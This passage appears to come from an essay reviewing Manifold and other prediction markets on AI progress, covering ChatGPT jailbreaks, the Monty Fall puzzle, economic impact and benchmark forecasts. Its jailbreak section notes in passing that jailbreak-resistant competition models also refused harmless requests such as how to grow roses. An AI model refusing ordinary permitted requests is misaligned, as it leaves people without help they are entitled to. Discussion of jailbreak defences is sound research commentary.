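Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, suggested that OpenAI had probably thought its precautions were serious but had nobody creative enough at breaking them. One person replied that this was a misunderstanding. They pointed out that OpenAI's launch post had warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and that the attacks weren't hard to find, so OpenAI very probably knew about the weakness and released ChatGPT anyway. They also defended the decision, arguing that anyone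 could find most of the information with a search engine, that OpenAI would suffer little embarrassment if users had to go out of their way to get a bad answer, and that a visible failure would encourage other researchers to work on the problem.

The reply is convincing about what OpenAI knew, but it doesn't refute Alexander. A company that knows its safeguards fail and can't fix them still lacks control, and the reply's author agreed that OpenAI had no working strategy. Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly so that the public would find its failures for free, which would make sense only if OpenAI expected some. Whether the release was reasonable depends mostly on how much harm a jailbroken ChatGPT could do, which in 2022 was probably not much.

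### Would anyone solve jailbreaks by the end of 2024?

No dated record shows a Manifold market on jailbreaks opening in December 2022. The best-documented market on the subject, Manifold's *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle*, dates from 2024. Its creator, John David Pressman, was responding to a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, known online as Davidad, who expected researchers to solve jailbreaks by the end of that year. Davidad had been impressed by a new paper on "short circuiting", a defence that interrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful.

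Pressman doubted that companies would deploy a solution immediately, so he didn't require them to. The market would resolve YES if, before the end of the year, three experts of Davidad's standing publicly said they believed jailbreaks had been solved in principle. "Solved" meant that a company could, with reasonable certainty, offer the public a model with dangerous capabilities without users accessing them. Pressman listed nine people who would qualify as experts, including himself and Davidad, but left the list open.

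Traders noticed that Pressman and Davidad held YES shares. Pressman offered to sell his and promised to write a full blog post explaining his reasons if he counted himself among the three. Another person on the list decided not to bet on NO because of the conflict of interest. These precautions were sensible, since the ruling depended on Pressman's view of who was an expert.

The comments also show why a good defence might not have been enough. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety reported in September that three models remained unbroken in a jailbreaking competition with about 500 registrants. Another trader replied that such models also refused harmless requests, such as instructions for growing roses. Pressman agreed that a solution had to leave the model useful enough that a company would want to release it. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because a model that refuses everything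 can't be jailbroken.

On December 17, 2024, the price was 4%, with 95 traders and two weeks left. NO was therefore by far the most likely resolution, although the price doesn't prove it.

Jailbreaks remained unsolved in 2026. Goertzel, in *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, proposes a design that would only approximate a secure model. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* describes solid defence as possible but still treats jailbreaks as a safety risk. MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, defends Alexander's broader claim in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, but applies it mainly to future systems much smarter than people. It quotes two OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that training based on human supervision would not work for such systems.

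The reply to Yudkowsky described ChatGPT's confident false statements, often called hallucinations, as a much bigger problem than jailbreaks. Manifold's market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* stood at 40% in February 2026, with 251 traders.

### The Monty Fall puzzle

Questions about whether GPT-4 would be much better than ChatGPT need a test that someone can run. One of Manifold's most popular GPT-4 markets used a probability puzzle called Monty Fall, a variant of the Monty Hall problem. In both, a game-show contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a car and the others goats.

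In Monty Hall, the host knows where the car is and deliberately opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which has the car two times out of three. In Monty Fall, the host doesn't know where the car is, trips, and accidentally opens a door that turns out to have a goat behind it. Switching now gives no advantage.

Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host reveals a goat behind door 3. Each door had a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. What differs is how likely the host was to reveal that goat in each case:

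| Car is behind | If the host knows | If the host falls at random into door 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each of these chances by 1/3 and divides by the total. For the host who falls, the probability that the car is behind door 2 is

(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 0) = 1/2

For the host who knows, it is

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 0) = 2/3

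A host who falls and opens a door by accident might have revealed the car. Since he revealed a goat, it's more likely that the contestant already has the car, because if the contestant has the car, both other doors hide goats.

*How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, a Manifold employee's review from March 2023, describes the GPT-4 version of the market as having perhaps the most consistent upward trend the employee had ever seen on the site. Traders were confident partly because Bing's chatbot solved the puzzle in its "precise" mode, and many expected GPT-4 to be more powerful than Bing and so to solve it too. GPT-4 got it wrong, although Bing had been running on GPT-4 all along.

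Bad luck doesn't explain the failure. Commenters on the review mentioned one person who had tried GPT-4 seven times and another who had tried it ten times, both without a correct answer. If it had answered correctly 30% of the time, the chance of 17 failures in a row would have been about 0.2%. Some commenters first thought Bing's precise mode might just make its answers less random, but a Microsoft executive had said this wasn't the difference. Different hidden instructions are another possible explanation.

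One commenter found that GPT-4 solved the puzzle every time if asked whether it was sure of its first answer. It could evidently do the reasoning but tended to begin with the answer to the more famous Monty Hall problem. The traders mistakenly treated capability as a single quantity, assuming that a model at least as good as Bing's would pass any test that Bing passed. A steady rise in price could not correct this mistake, because each new success by Bing was evidence about Bing's setup as well as its model.

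### The argument over the GPT-5 version

Under the rules of the successor market, Manifold's *Will GPT-5 get the Monty Fall problem correct?*, its creator, Leo Spitz, would put the puzzle to GPT-5 personally or through a friend and count only the first answer. The market could resolve YES only if GPT-5 said that switching gave no advantage.

Several traders said this was the wrong answer to Spitz's puzzle. In his text, the contestant picks door 1 and the host falls into door 3. One trader argued that the odds are even only if the host could also have fallen into the contestant's door, and that otherwise the puzzle was the same as Monty Hall.

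A more general formula settles the matter. Let a be the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2, and b the chance that he opens it when the car is behind door 1. Once door 3 has revealed a goat, switching wins with probability

a / (a + b)

If the host falls by accident, where he lands doesn't depend on where the car is, so a equals b and the answer is 1/2. This is true whether or not he could have fallen into door 1.

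The objecting trader's list of cases leads to the same result. If the fall could hit any door, the probability that the contestant picks the car and then sees a goat behind another door is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. The probability that the contestant picks a goat and then sees the other goat is 2/3 × 1/3, also 2/9. Switching loses in the first case and wins in the second, so switching and staying are equally likely to win.

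The formula also covers a variant in Manifold's *Will ChatGPT get the Monty Crawl problem correct on Dec. 1, 2024?*, which had five traders. Here the host knows where the car is, but always opens the leftmost door he can. If the contestant has picked door 1 and the car is there, the host opens door 2. So if he opens door 3, b is 0 and switching is certain to win.

Another trader thought that even human experts would disagree about Spitz's wording, so any price above 70% or below 30% was too confident. But Spitz had specified which answer counted as YES, so the ambiguity mattered only if it would confuse GPT-5. The wording still confused many models in 2024. One trader gave the puzzle to several chatbots ten times each. Command R+ and Claude 3 Opus correctly chose not to switch all ten times, while of two unreleased chatbots with joke names, one was right three times and the other never was.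 But Claude 3 Opus usually gave the wrong probabilities, and it reached the wrong conclusion when another trader removed the randomness from its answers.

Under Spitz's rules, the market would still resolve YES if the model reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and it would resolve NO if a generally reliable model gave one unlucky answer. A model might also have seen the puzzle in its training data, as one trader suspected of Claude 2. The traders may have made this more likely for GPT-5 by publishing the puzzle and arguing over its solution.

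The price on Manifold was 75% in September 2024 and 84% the following April. By July 2025, after a trader had posted a complete and correct solution from OpenAI's GPT-4.5, it had reached 91%, with 88 traders. Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) dates GPT-5's release to August 7, 2025, so the 91% was a forecast made before anyone could run the test. GPT-4.5's success makes a YES ruling likely, but no dated record shows GPT-5's first answer to Spitz.

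### Speed, money and wording

In other markets, traders bet on whether AI would change the economy or whether rivals would overtake OpenAI, and they could lose these bets even if they judged the technology correctly.

Manifold's *Will AI have a sudden trillion+ dollar impact* had a deadline at the end of 2023. Early comments refer to PaLM and DALL-E, two AI models from before ChatGPT, and to a period of a year and a half, so the market probably opened in mid-2022. By a trillion-dollar impact, the creator meant something obviously life-changing for ordinary people, such as virtual assistants better than well-paid humans. The creator also required that friends and relatives who paid no attention to AI be extremely aware of the change.

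The market had 86 traders and resolved NO. The creator thought ChatGPT had come closest. It spread so fast that it may well have met the awareness condition, but it had not produced a trillion dollars of value by the end of 2023.

Traders also argued about how to measure the money. The creator suggested that a trillion-dollar valuation for OpenAI might count. Another trader objected that a company's valuation includes profits investors expect many years later, while the market covered effects by the end of 2023. The objection is right, and without it the market could have resolved YES just because investors were optimistic.

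Manifold's *Will a large language model substantially assist* required an app with at least $5,000 in revenue in 2023, for which a language model had written a substantial part of the code or other material and saved the developers some time. The creator planned to search Google and Twitter for an example, then ask on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The price was 90%, with 22 traders. The market was still unresolved in April 2025, when traders were asking for a ruling and one suggested NO because nobody had supplied proof.

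Such an app very likely existed, since $5,000 is a small sum and many programmers were using these tools in 2023. But developers rarely publish both an app's revenue and a model's share of the work. If the event was 99% likely and the market's creator had a 60% chance of finding proof, the market should have been at about 59%. It was at 90%, so traders were either confident that proof would turn up or hadn't thought about it.

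A bot that placed bets using GPT-4 also commented on this market. It called a price of 92.85% slightly inflated but recommended betting Ṁ30 on YES. If the true probability were 85%, for example, that bet would lose about Ṁ2.5 on average. The creator replied that anyone who thinks a price is too high should bet on NO or not bet at all.

Manifold's *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT* was much larger, with 769 traders. They bet on whether a competitor would strongly surpass all of OpenAI's models before the end of 2024, and the market resolved NO. It must have opened between ChatGPT's launch and May 2023, because the creator had revised the description by then, after GPT-4's release. A rival model could win by being undoubtedly the most accurate, reliable and capable. If people disagreed about that, a large advantage in popularity would decide the outcome. ChatGPT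 was by far the best-known chatbot, so a rival that was only somewhat better would probably have lost. The NO resolution therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had the best model on every task, or that its competitors had stopped improving.

Accrue lists a similar market with a nearer deadline, on whether any group would match GPT-4's ability with text by October 2023, as resolved, with 88 traders and a last price of 2%. The criteria for Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a better score on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be specified later. That market resolved N/A, which returned the mana of its 73 traders without settling the question.

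Developers could also have chosen to slow progress. In Manifold's market *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, 101 traders bet on whether either company would say by the end of June 2023 that it was delaying some of its work on capabilities for safety reasons. The market resolved NO.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because they produce a number. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on several of them. The two most important were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Forecasters badly underestimated the first year of progress. They predicted a score of 12.7% on MATH for mid-2022, and the actual score was 50.3%.

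Steinhardt reviewed the next round after June 30, 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. He had published his own forecasts as probability distributions in July 2022. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. He ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself. Forecasters on Hypermind, another prediction site, did well on MATH but predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

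In a separate tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records on general questions, initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. AI passed that level a year early. The superforecasters had missed Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% around the time they were forecasting. The tournament's AI experts did better, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva.

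The worst of these forecasts were too pessimistic about AI, whereas traders in the GPT-4 Monty Fall market were too optimistic. A benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of problems, so a model can improve greatly while still failing on one particular puzzle, such as Monty Fall.

Forecasting questions about benchmarks can have wording problems too. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH by writing and running code, which would count only if a question allowed calculators. One commenter on Steinhardt's review argued against allowing them, because the forecasting questions assumed that the model had no calculator and a simple script makes many of the problems much easier. Another preferred to count such tools.

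The MMLU score is also relevant to Manifold's *In what year will an OpenAI natural language processing model*, whose creator works in biomedical sciences. Traders predict when OpenAI's model will answer ten well-engineered prompts in that field better than the creator can. The creator found ChatGPT's answers convincing but wrong too often to be useful. This suggests that the market opened soon after ChatGPT's release, though its opening date isn't recorded. In April 2026, the expected year was 2036.

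That seems much too late for the kind of task in the creator's example, a textbook passage on how hormones control the body's water balance. But the figure is an average from only 23 traders, and an even split of the probability between 2026 and 2046 would give the same result. It also depends on when the creator makes the comparison and concedes.

Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a clearer test of whether rapid progress would continue. It records a disagreement between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano put the chance of a gold-medal performance by the end of 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought this result unlikely.

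The ability that had surprised people in ChatGPT soon needed much less hardware. Accrue lists a market on whether a model comparable to the ChatGPT of February 2023 would run on the best available iPhone by January 2026. It had 41 traders and a last price of 98%. A companion market on the same question for GPT-4 closed at 96%.
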